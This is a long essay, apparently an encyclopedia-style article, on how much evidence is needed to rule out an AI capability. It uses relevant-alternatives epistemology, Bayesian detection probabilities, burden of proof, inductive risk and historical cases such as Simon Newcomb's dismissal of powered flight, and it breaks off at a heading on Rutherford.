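# Ruling out an AI capability: how much investigation a negative claim needs

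## What does it mean to rule out a hypothesis?

A negative claim about artificial intelligence (AI) states that a particular system, a kind of system or any machine cannot do a given thing. Sceptics make such claims when they argue that people overrate the technology, users make them when a chatbot fails at a task, and AI developers make them about their own products. A company that concludes its new system cannot help with weapons design, for example, may release it with lighter safeguards, so a mistake could cause serious harm. Nearly every negative claim rests on a search that found nothing or an argument that there is nothing to find. How well either supports the claim depends on how thorough it was and on exactly what the claim covers.

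### Five claims in one sentence

A local historian photographs a page of an eighteenth-century parish register, gives the picture to a chatbot and asks for a transcription. Half the surnames come back wrong. "AI can't read old handwriting," the historian tells a colleague. That sentence can mean at least five things, here in order of rising strength:

1. The system failed this test. This model misread this page on this occasion.
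2. It would fail even if the tester made more effort, with a sharper photograph, clearer instructions or several attempts.
3. It would fail however anyone prompted, equipped or further trained it, even with a list of local surnames to consult and a thousand corrected pages in the same clerk's hand to learn from.
4. No system of its kind can do it.
5. No machine ever will.

The claims differ in the systems, tasks, methods of use and period of time they cover. Each implies the ones above it, though the last, "no machine ever will", does so only as a claim about ability, since otherwise it could be true merely because nobody built such a machine. So nobody should be more confident of a claim further down the list than of one further up, and a single success can disprove several at once. If the model correctly transcribes a sharper photograph, it still failed the original test, but every stronger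 claim is false.

Even a report of a failed test supports a weaker conclusion than people tend to draw from it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because a model can fail through an unlucky run, ambiguous wording or a fault in how the scoring software reads the answer. The paper defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across a group of similar test items. By that definition, the historian would need to test a fair number of pages of similar age, handwriting and condition before saying even that this model reads such pages badly.

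*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities from absent ones, which helps separate the claim that more effort would not help from the claim that no training would help. A latent capability is one that prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out. The model can acquire an absent capability only through explicit training. If the skill of reading the register is latent, the historian would be wrong to claim that more effort would not help. If it is absent, that claim holds, but a month of training might still refute the claim that no training would help. The paper counts a capability as present only when the average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording, so an ability that appears under only one peculiar phrasing would not qualify. This standard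 is sensible for someone choosing a tool but wrong for someone worried about misuse, since a misuser needs only one phrasing that works.

A model can also fail a task for a different reason than the claim gives. Suppose the historian asks how old a bride was at her wedding, which requires reading two dates and subtracting one from the other, and the model gets it wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, separates such steps by measuring the probability of success with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and with false ones. It calls these the model's natural, intrinsic and resilience capability, respectively. A model that scores low without help but high when given the correct dates can do the arithmetic. The claim to investigate would then be "it can't read these dates", because "it can't work out ages" would be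 too broad.

### "Cannot" and its weaker neighbours

People also say "cannot" when their evidence supports only a weaker claim. "The model does not do this reliably" is about how often it succeeds. "Nobody has shown that it can" is about the research so far, and it can be true even of a model that does the task perfectly. "It probably cannot" expresses a degree of belief, which may be high or low, and anyone who says it should explain what that belief is based on.

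Reliability causes the most confusion, because a success rate has no natural point at which "can" begins. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning in language models, sorts tasks into three regions by the probability that a model solves them within a given computing budget. In the lowest region, that probability is so close to zero that success is a statistical impossibility. In the highest, it is above a chosen threshold, and the model solves tasks stably enough to exclude lucky guesses. Results in the middle region vary widely. A model that transcribes one page in five correctly belongs in the middle, so it would be wrong to say that it cannot read the register, though nobody should rely on it. If attempts are independent, ten tries at a page with a 20% success rate give an 89% chance of at least one correct transcription, which is much more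 useful to someone who can recognise the correct one. The "impossible" region is also relative to the model's current parameters, the numbers that training sets. More training may move a task out of that region, so even a measured success rate of practically zero does not show that no training would help.

### Which possibilities may an inquirer ignore?

Evidence rules out a hypothesis when it excludes every way the hypothesis could be true that matters for the purpose at hand. Here the hypothesis is that the model *can* read the register. That could be true despite the bad transcription if, for example, the photograph was blurred, the instructions were unclear, or the model needed a second try. It is hard to decide which possibilities matter, a problem philosophers first met in a debate about everyday knowledge.

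In *Epistemic Operators*, Dretske (1970) described a parent at a zoo who looks into a pen marked "Zebras" and tells a child that the animals are zebras. Most people would say that the parent knows this. But if the animals are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo has painted with stripes, and the parent has not checked for paint. Painted mules in the same pen would look the same. Dretske answered that knowledge requires evidence against only the relevant alternatives, meaning those that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. He accepted the odd consequence that the parent knows the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules. Stine (1976) defended ignoring the mules on the simpler grounds that, in an honest zoo under normal circumstances, nobody needs to reject that hypothesis.

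Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, turned the idea into a definition. A person knows that something is so if the person's evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is not so, except for those "that we are properly ignoring". Under Lewis's rules, a person may not ignore the possibility that actually obtains, one that the person believes (or ought to believe) to a sufficient degree, or one that noticeably resembles either sort. People may presume that perception, memory and testimony are working, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation is true. They may also ignore whatever everyone around them routinely ignores. All these permissions lapse easily. When error would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief makes a possibility relevant. Lewis's jurors may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was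 the world's greatest dog-trainer.

One of Lewis's examples is a negative claim based on a search. Someone looks around a study, does not see Possum the cat, and concludes that Possum is not there. In many contexts that person knows this, even though Possum might be in a closed desk drawer. If the person also opens the drawers and finds no cat, they know the same thing better, because they have checked a possibility they had previously ignored. Their knowledge is also more stable, meaning that it is more likely to survive when somebody asks about the drawers.

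An untried prompt in AI testing is like an unopened drawer in a search, since it might reveal the capability. A clumsy test can also make a capable model look incapable, much as paint could make a mule look like a zebra. Zoos don't paint mules, but ambiguous instructions and faulty scoring are common in testing, so by Lewis's rules the historian may not ignore them.

Not every case is that easy. The standing objection to the relevant alternatives approach is that nobody has said which alternatives an inquirer must rule out and which they may ignore. Dretske conceded in a footnote that the definition of a relevant alternative was not "very illuminating". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* reports that no answer has won wide acceptance. It adds that defenders also disagree about whether eliminating an alternative takes enough evidence to know that it is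 false, very good reason to think it is false, or only a belief that it is false which is reasonable without evidence.

Vogel (1999), in *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, rejected all the leading proposals for what makes an alternative relevant. One proposal is that an alternative is relevant when it is probable enough. If E is probable enough and F is far-fetched, "E or F" is at least as probable as E, so it is also relevant and calls for evidence against it. But evidence good enough to reject "E or F" is presumably good enough to reject F, so the far-fetched alternative had to be excluded after all. A second proposal is that attention makes an alternative relevant. A defence lawyer could then destroy a jury's knowledge of who robbed a bank just by describing how the night watchman might, at astronomical odds, have guessed the combination of the vault. Vogel thinks the jury still knows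 that the watchman did no such thing. A third proposal is that an alternative is relevant when it resembles actual events. But cars vanish and buildings burn every day, so hardly anyone would know anything about what lies out of sight. Lewis had tried to prevent this by requiring that the resemblance be salient (noticeable in the context). Vogel replied with the example of a shop where, unknown to anyone, some bottles marked "Aspirin" contain a different drug. A customer who picks up a good bottle does not know that it holds aspirin, even though the danger is salient to nobody.

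A critic of an AI test can always name one more prompt that the tester did not try. If mentioning a prompt were enough to make it relevant, critics could defeat any negative claim about a capability. But a bug in the scoring software undermines the result even if no one has thought of it.

Probably the most usable response is Gardiner's in *Relevance and Risk*, which treats the account as a framework that can take different standards of remoteness. Mentioning a possibility does not by itself make it relevant. A possibility may be close because it is a normal source of error for people with that sort of evidence, because there is positive evidence for it, or because a profession's conventions require its members to check. After a child dies on a trampoline, a police investigator has to consider whether a parent did it, though a grief counsellor can disregard the possibility. More remote possibilities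 also become relevant when an error would be more serious. Remembering that the bank had customers on a Saturday six months ago is enough for someone who can pay in a cheque at leisure, but not for someone who faces eviction if the bank turns out to be closed.

Gardiner also distinguishes eliminating a possibility from addressing it. A tester addresses a possibility by splitting it into narrower ones and making sure that each is either eliminated by the evidence or too remote to matter. For example, the possibility that the model can do the task but the prompt was bad covers infinitely many prompts. A tester can't try them all, but can try the kinds that usually make a difference and ignore the bizarre ones.

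This approach doesn't supply the principled line Vogel demands, which is a serious fault in a definition of knowledge but less of a problem for a working rule. Someone who makes a negative claim can list which possibilities the tests excluded and which ones the claim ignores. Others can then dispute each item, taking into account how harmful a mistake would be.

### How much a failed test should change a belief

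Elimination has a second difficulty. In Lewis's strict sense, evidence eliminates a possibility only if the evidence would have been different had that possibility been true. Capable models sometimes fail tests, so a failed test eliminates very little. It only makes one explanation, that the model is incapable or that it is capable but failed this time, more probable than the other. This would not have troubled Lewis, who called talk of knowledge a "handy but humble approximation" for creatures who cannot live up to perfectly Bayesian standards. The Bayesian calculation for a single failed test is short enough to do in full.

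Bayes' rule states how a new result should change the odds on a hypothesis:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the model has the capability and the result is a failed test, so the ratio is the chance that a capable model fails the test divided by the chance that an incapable model fails it.

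How strongly a negative result counts against a capability depends on the detection probability, the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. This is close to Deborah Mayo's idea in the philosophy of statistics that a hypothesis has been severely tested to the extent that it has passed tests that probably would have found errors if there were any. *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) combines her account with the relevant-alternatives framework. For the hypothesis "this model cannot read the register", the error would be that the model can read it, so a severe test is one with a high detection probability.

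Suppose the historian starts with a 50% probability that the model has the capability, and an incapable model always fails the test, which is realistic because no model gets forty surnames right by luck. If the test would reveal the capability 80% of the time, a capable model fails 20% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 0.2 to 1. After a failure, odds of 1 to 1 become 0.2 to 1, and the probability that the model has the capability is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or about 17%. If the test would reveal the capability only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 to 1 and the remaining probability is 0.7 divided by 1.7, or about 41%. A page of wrong surnames is therefore fairly strong evidence against the capability in the first case and very weak evidence in the second.

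Lowering the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to 1% requires posterior odds of 1 to 99. The investigation can therefore miss a capable model at most once in 99 times, so its detection probability must be about 99%. The required detection probability rises with the starting probability, from about 91% for someone who starts at 10% to about 99.9% for someone who starts at 90%.

| Detection probability | Left after a failure, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
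|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

These figures assume that the tester knows the detection probability, which is seldom true. Suppose a test detects the capability 99% of the time when it works as designed, but the tester allows a 10% chance that an unnoticed fault makes it useless. The effective detection probability is then about 89%, and a model that fails the test still has about a 10% chance of having the capability, instead of 1%. False positives also weaken the evidence from a failure. On a four-option multiple-choice question, an incapable model passes a quarter of the time, so with 80% detection, a model that fails still has a 21% chance of having the capability. Repeated trials can raise the detection probability, provided that they do not all miss for the same reason.

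A failed search is evidence against a thing's existence whenever the search would have been more likely to succeed if the thing existed, and it is strong evidence only when success would then have been very likely. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober illustrated this in 2009 with intermediate fossils. If finding one would support the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it, but only slightly if the chance of finding one was small to begin with.

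Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic view does not fit the sciences of the deep past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence although they seldom had much reason to expect any. On Brewer's "Pragmatic View", such appeals are warranted because they provide a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. Good researchers do use weak negative results this way, and the historian could do the same by asking whether the photograph or the scoring caused the negative result. This is a reason to keep working on the question, but it does not justify treating 41% as if it were 1%.

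A hypothesis can be improbable without having been ruled out. Gardiner gives the example of a fair twenty-sided die, which has a 95% chance of landing between one and nineteen, though nothing has addressed the possibility that it lands on twenty. A tester left with 5% doubt can be in the same position if all of that doubt comes from one identifiable cause, such as bad lighting in the photographs. Taking new photographs would then do more to resolve the doubt than any amount of further testing on the old ones.

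A test's detection probability also depends on the scope of the hypothesis. If a model can read such pages when asked plainly, a plain request with a decent photograph might detect this 80% of the time. If the hypothesis is that the model could learn to read them with further training, the same request might have a detection probability of 10%, and failure would lower a 50% belief only to 47%. If the hypothesis is that some machine will eventually read them, the request has practically no chance of detecting it.

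The largest differences in the table are between entries in the same row. Two people who agree that a test detects the capability 80% of the time, and who see the same failure, can reasonably put the probability of the capability at 2% and 64% because they started with different probabilities. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability but doesn't determine what it should be.

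## Who carries the burden of proof when a technology is speculative?

People who start from different probabilities often argue about who has to prove what. A sceptic says that anyone who predicts machines doing most scientific work must first show that such machines are possible. A safety official says that a company must show that its new model can't help someone make a weapon. Both are assigning the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence. Where that burden falls determines what people presume when evidence is lacking. The sceptic and the official could both be right, because the burden works differently in debating, forming a belief and making a decision.

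### Debate, belief and decision

In a debate, the burden of proof is a duty to give other people evidence. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, call this a dialectical burden. Outside institutions such as courts, they treat it mostly as a rule of thumb for arguing efficiently. For example, someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct need not support the claim, but anyone who denies it should give evidence. The burden can also move. If a drill sergeant doubts that a recruit is in pain, the recruit can mention that a girder fell on him, and the sergeant may then owe a reason for still doubting him.

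For someone forming a belief, the burden of proof is a duty to have evidence, whether or not anybody asks for it. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when truth is the only aim, this burden falls equally on both sides. Anything that raises the probability that a machine will do something lowers the probability that it won't by the same amount, so neither side can hold the other to a stricter standard. An equal burden does not make every claim 50% likely, because the record of what machines have done so far is also evidence.

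When a decision depends on a claim, the burden of proof can be uneven because one mistake may be worse than the other. For example, a man wants to clean the gutters, but the only ladder long enough may not be safe. He shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it is safe, even if he has no evidence that it is unsafe, because he values his life more than clean gutters. If he were instead late for an appointment and had to choose between two roads, a mistake would be equally bad either way, so the burden would be even.

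*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) examines an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B opposes it. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money, so B can win without arguing. Suppose A is selling shares in a company that promises an automated scientist. A then carries the burden of proof, as the sceptic says. Now suppose M is an official deciding whether a laboratory may drop its safeguards against misuse of the same system. If M remains in doubt, the safeguards stay, so the burden falls on whoever says the dangerous capability is absent.

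The same paper responds to the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who had called it a "hasty transference" to apply the legal notion of burden of proof to everyday argument. They have a point about beliefs, since two people discussing the future of AI can each adjust their probabilities a little, whereas a court must reach a verdict and so needs a standard such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a developer who must either release a model or hold it back needs a threshold as much as a court does.

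### The sceptic's case

Ted Sanders, who took the sceptical side in a long debate among forecasters about whether AI threatens human survival, suggests that the two sides argue so differently because only the sceptics can point to the historical record. The worried side predicts "an imminent departure from historical precedent" and has to explain why the future will differ. So far, nobody has built an AI with general human-level ability, no technology has killed everyone, none that could kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain runs without people.

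Bayes' rule supports Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 takes evidence that is 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim starts at 1 in 10, the evidence needs to be only nine times as probable.

Sceptics also object that there are too many possibilities to refute one by one. In a 1952 essay, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to find, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody should believe this claim, even though it can't be disproved. If being impossible to disprove were enough to make a claim believable, people would have to believe every such claim that anyone could invent.

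Russell's teapot example works because people know that teapots come from potteries and that somebody would have had to launch one into space. Telescopes would miss the teapot even if it were there, so disbelief in it rests entirely on this background knowledge. For AI, the background knowledge includes large companies spending enormous sums to build the capability in question. The example therefore shows that believers owe some positive reason for taking a possibility seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they have one.

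The appeal to precedent also depends on how one describes the precedent. "Nobody has ever built one" is true of every invention until somebody does. "Machines keep taking over tasks that only people could do" is also a precedent, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Sanders is less dismissive than the argument might suggest. A paper Sanders co-wrote estimated a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, would arrive by 2043, and a 41% chance that it would arrive by 2100.

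Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, stress that people who expect AI to transform society carry a heavy argumentative burden. It is heaviest for those they call strong transformationalists, who hold that the change is inevitable and so must rule out every way progress might stall. But sceptics who make forecasts also rely on assumptions. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States the figure has since reached about 92%.

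### Is transformative AI such an extraordinary claim?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how good a forecast of radical change has to be before anyone should take it seriously. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, particularly systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Like most people, he at first found such forecasts too wild.

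Karnofsky begins by explaining that reaction. When a claim sounds too wild, there is usually some simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. For example, a founder's claim that "my startup is going to be the next Google" looks improbable given the huge number of startups that weren't. Each such view gives a starting probability, which one can use to work out how much more evidence the claim needs. He then goes through the views that make transformative AI look improbable.

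The first objection is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance, but if humanity's future is about as long as its past, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answers that this century is clearly not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. If a civilisation spanning the galaxy is likely to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching it. He concedes that this is still lower than his estimate by a factor of about a hundred.

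He then turns to the record of failure. An Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors" used little more than how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and their lack of success to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. It built on an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. In Laplace's classic solution, after *n* years of failure the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, 65 years of failure leave a 19% chance of success in the following 15 years. A thousand years would leave 1.5%. The formula is too generous here because it assigns a 50% chance to the first year. The report's best guesses were lower, at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. In both versions, a short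 run of failures is weak evidence that something is very hard.

The third view is that growth of 30% a year or more looks absurd because the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky replies that growth accelerated over most of history, and that one model of the long-run trend projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He also argues that people exaggerate how often AI researchers have raised false alarms. He objects to general rules such as "ignore anyone who says their cause is hugely important" because somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and such rules would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't.

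Critics have disputed several of these steps. The claim about centuries is stronger than it needs to be, since AI could transform society this century even if something bigger happens later. The argument about growth may be out of date. Earlier doublings of the world economy generally brought faster growth, but since 1965 the economy has doubled three times while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to about 3%. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. However, Karnofsky said he offered the growth projection as a perspective on the burden of proof, not as his main forecast. On that reading, steady growth is a reason for some doubt but hardly for dismissal.

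Critics also point to the many religious movements that have expected the imminent end of the existing order. Karnofsky's reply to general rules applies here too. If people always ignored such predictions, the one generation that needed the warning would miss it, but all the others would avoid a false alarm. Whether the rule is worth following depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

The argument about past failures seems methodologically the strongest, and it shows how much more evidence is needed. Going from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 takes evidence about seven times as probable if he is right as if he is wrong, and going from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes a factor of eight. Those are ordinary requirements that a decent body of evidence about AI itself could meet. Karnofsky deliberately left that evidence out of the starting point, and five years of rapid progress have since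 added a great deal to it.

### When "nobody has shown it" is a good argument

"It can't be done, because nobody has shown that it can" is an argument from ignorance, a form that textbooks have treated as a fallacy since John Locke. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) contrast a terrible argument of this form, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", with one that may be good, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form are legitimate.

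The weight of a negative result depends on how good the search was. Suppose that a drug has an even chance of being toxic, and that a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of harmless ones. A positive result makes it 93% probable that the drug is toxic, but a negative result makes it only 76% probable that the drug is harmless. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, positive results are the stronger evidence whenever a test does better than chance and clears harmless drugs more reliably than it catches toxic ones. Most tests of AI capabilities are probably like this, since capable models often fail and incapable ones seldom succeed by luck. One success therefore tends to be stronger evidence that a model has a capability than one failure is that it lacks it.

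A search can also be good because the record is complete. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton gave the example of a railway timetable. If it doesn't list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, a traveller can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Hahn and colleagues add a case where completeness comes in degrees. The organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that Smith is coming if no one has replied yet, but good evidence if everyone has. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states the usual condition, that if the claim were true people would know it, but also presents some arguments as cogent without that condition.

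Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends such arguments as common and legitimate, but also examines their abuse in the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings. Senator Joseph McCarthy counted it against one official that nothing in the files disproved that he had Communist connections. The lack of disproof was not evidence against the official, because nobody compiles a list of the Communists an official does not know.

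When nobody has shown that an AI can do something, the strength of that evidence depends on how many people have tried. If thousands of people have tried to make current models perform a popular task, and would gladly have published a success, the lack of published successes is evidence that the models can't do it. It is very weak evidence about machines that nobody has built. Dangerous capabilities are harder to judge, because fewer people test for them and some results stay secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Medicine once had a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recounts that early drug approvals treated an absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide,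 regulators kept relying on trials but required them to be large enough to detect such harm.

### "Impossible" and "I don't know"

A good argument that nobody has shown a thing to be possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Aijaz and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan's view that someone who calls a thing impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument". They say this could mean that people may believe the thing possible without any evidence, which they consider very controversial, or only that the person who says "impossible" has to argue first in a debate. Even on the second reading, someone who declares that no machine will ever do original mathematics or run a company has to argue first.

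Being unable to prove that a technology is impossible does little to show that it is coming. No one can prove that ghosts are impossible either, and a technology that is possible may still be unlikely or, if likely, far off.

People who suspend judgement need no evidence, because they have claimed nothing. But as Aijaz and colleagues note, the claim that nobody *should* have a view needs support like any other. Some AI sceptics hold something close to it. Fisher and Severini describe strong sceptics, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think that long-term forecasts of technology are either meaningless or not worth prioritising. They may be right, but their position is much harder to defend than "I don't know".

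Suspending judgement is also much less useful to someone who has to make a decision. A man who needs a ladder to clean his gutters can suspend judgement about its safety for as long as he likes, but he still has to either climb it or leave the job undone.

### How the cost of an error sets the standard

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable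 chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection, as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, by arguing that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which requires the same judgement again. But a tester can be 17% confident of something without accepting any further hypothesis about that figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

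Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better answer by showing that scientists must choose which errors to risk long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxins, and the study became central to regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven experts disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as harmless would make dioxins look safer than they are and endanger the public, while counting every one as a cancer would burden industry with needless rules. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

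The study's size also limited what it could detect. Each group had 50 female rats, so if the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of them, there would be about a 60% chance that it caused no extra cancers in the group. An apparently safe dose might have had an effect too small for the study to detect. People who test AI face similar choices when they decide how many attempts to pay for and whether a half-correct answer counts as a success. If they report only a final probability, whoever has to act on it can't see those choices.

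### How improbable is improbable enough?

A short calculation turns these considerations into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Let C be the cost of a needless precaution, and L the additional loss from wrongly dismissing the capability. Someone who acts as if the capability is absent loses L with probability *p*, an expected loss of *p* × L. Someone who takes the precaution wastes C with probability 1 − *p*, an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C. Acting as if the capability is absent is the better choice only when *p* × L is less than (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to:

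**p < C / (C + L)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%, and one should act on whichever possibility is more likely. If L is 99 times C, the limit is 1%. With Bayes' rule, the limit determines how likely a test must be to detect the capability, if present, before a model's failure justifies dropping the precaution. This assumes that a model without the capability always fails the test.

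| L as a multiple of C | Probability must be below | Detection needed, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 95% | 53% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 91% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |

The rule governs actions, not beliefs. A developer who puts the probability of a dangerous capability at 5% thinks the model almost certainly lacks it, but should still keep the safeguards if L is 99 times C. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

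The limit falls towards zero as L grows, which is a problem because anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster seems able to justify any precaution. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger offers Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. However little Pascal trusts the mugger, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

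Part of the reply is that L should be the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probability, rather than the worst possible loss. If wrongly dismissing a capability would lead to catastrophe once in 10,000 cases, only a ten-thousandth of the catastrophe's harm belongs in L. L also excludes harm that the precaution wouldn't prevent. Precautions could lead to disasters too. Holding back a model might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and someone who counts unsupported stories on one side must count them on the other. People can invent unlimited stories like these to support any course of action.

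Douglas adds that it is implausible to care about only one kind of error, so C can never be zero. That is true, but a large enough L would still outweigh it. Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as one in a billion. Any such floor is arbitrary, and a real danger can fall below it if people divide the danger into enough small parts and consider each separately.

None of this gives a clear cut-off. The points about averages and opposing stories are good answers to invented losses, but they don't justify dismissing a large loss that could come about in a known way. The chain reaction that Rudner mentioned was such a loss. The project's physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead with the bomb after concluding that it could not. When L is very large, investigation is often the first precaution worth taking, because the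 effort is so small compared with the possible loss.

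## What can be learned from past dismissals of new technologies?

Lists of expert predictions mostly feature experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. They seldom include correct negative claims, such as physicists' conclusion that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The lists therefore show only that experts can be wrong. The individual cases are more useful because they show what each expert had investigated and how far the claim went beyond it.

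### Newcomb on the flying machine

In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, at first declined to answer yes or no. He predicted that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. By the end of the article, he had concluded that a machine able to carry even one man would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force.

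Two years later Newcomb put the claim more strongly. In an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, he wrote that he thought it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could not make a practical machine for flying people over long distances. He reprinted the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

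People soon remembered Newcomb's claim as broader than it was. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said he had called the heavier-than-air machine "a mechanical absurdity". But he had allowed that the twentieth century might discover natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. His narrower claim was also wrong. Eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared, the Wright brothers flew a machine made of spruce, muslin and wire, with a petrol engine. By October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing.

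Newcomb's main argument was about size. He imagined a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. Suppose the machine weighs a quarter as much as the button. Doubling every dimension makes the machine eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so at the same speed they hold up four times the total weight. The bigger machine can carry three buttons. After another doubling it can carry four, and after a third it can't even lift itself.

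The arithmetic is right, but the premise "at the same speed" is weak. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can support its eightfold weight by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew this, having explained earlier in the same chapter that a plane ten feet square could bear a man at a few hundred feet a second, and that the whole problem was to reach the necessary speed. The larger machine would need roughly eleven times the power to carry eight times the weight. Whether it could fly therefore depended on how much power an engine could produce for its weight, which Newcomb never tried to estimate. The inventor Samuel Langley, whose failed trial had prompted the article, already had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed around 200 pounds, and the Wrights needed only about 12 horsepower.

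The argument also applied only to enlarging a single design. When Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead, Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" but still concluded that no possible combination would work.

Newcomb also thought that an aviator who slowed down would fall "a dead mass". Yet the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides without an engine in the 1890s, and *Chanute Experiments* recounts how his example gave others the courage to try full-sized machines. Newcomb left gliders out of his argument, but he counted the inventor Hiram Maxim's failure to follow up a promising experiment as evidence against flight, though inventors give up for many reasons, including lack of money.

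### Rutherford's "moonshine"

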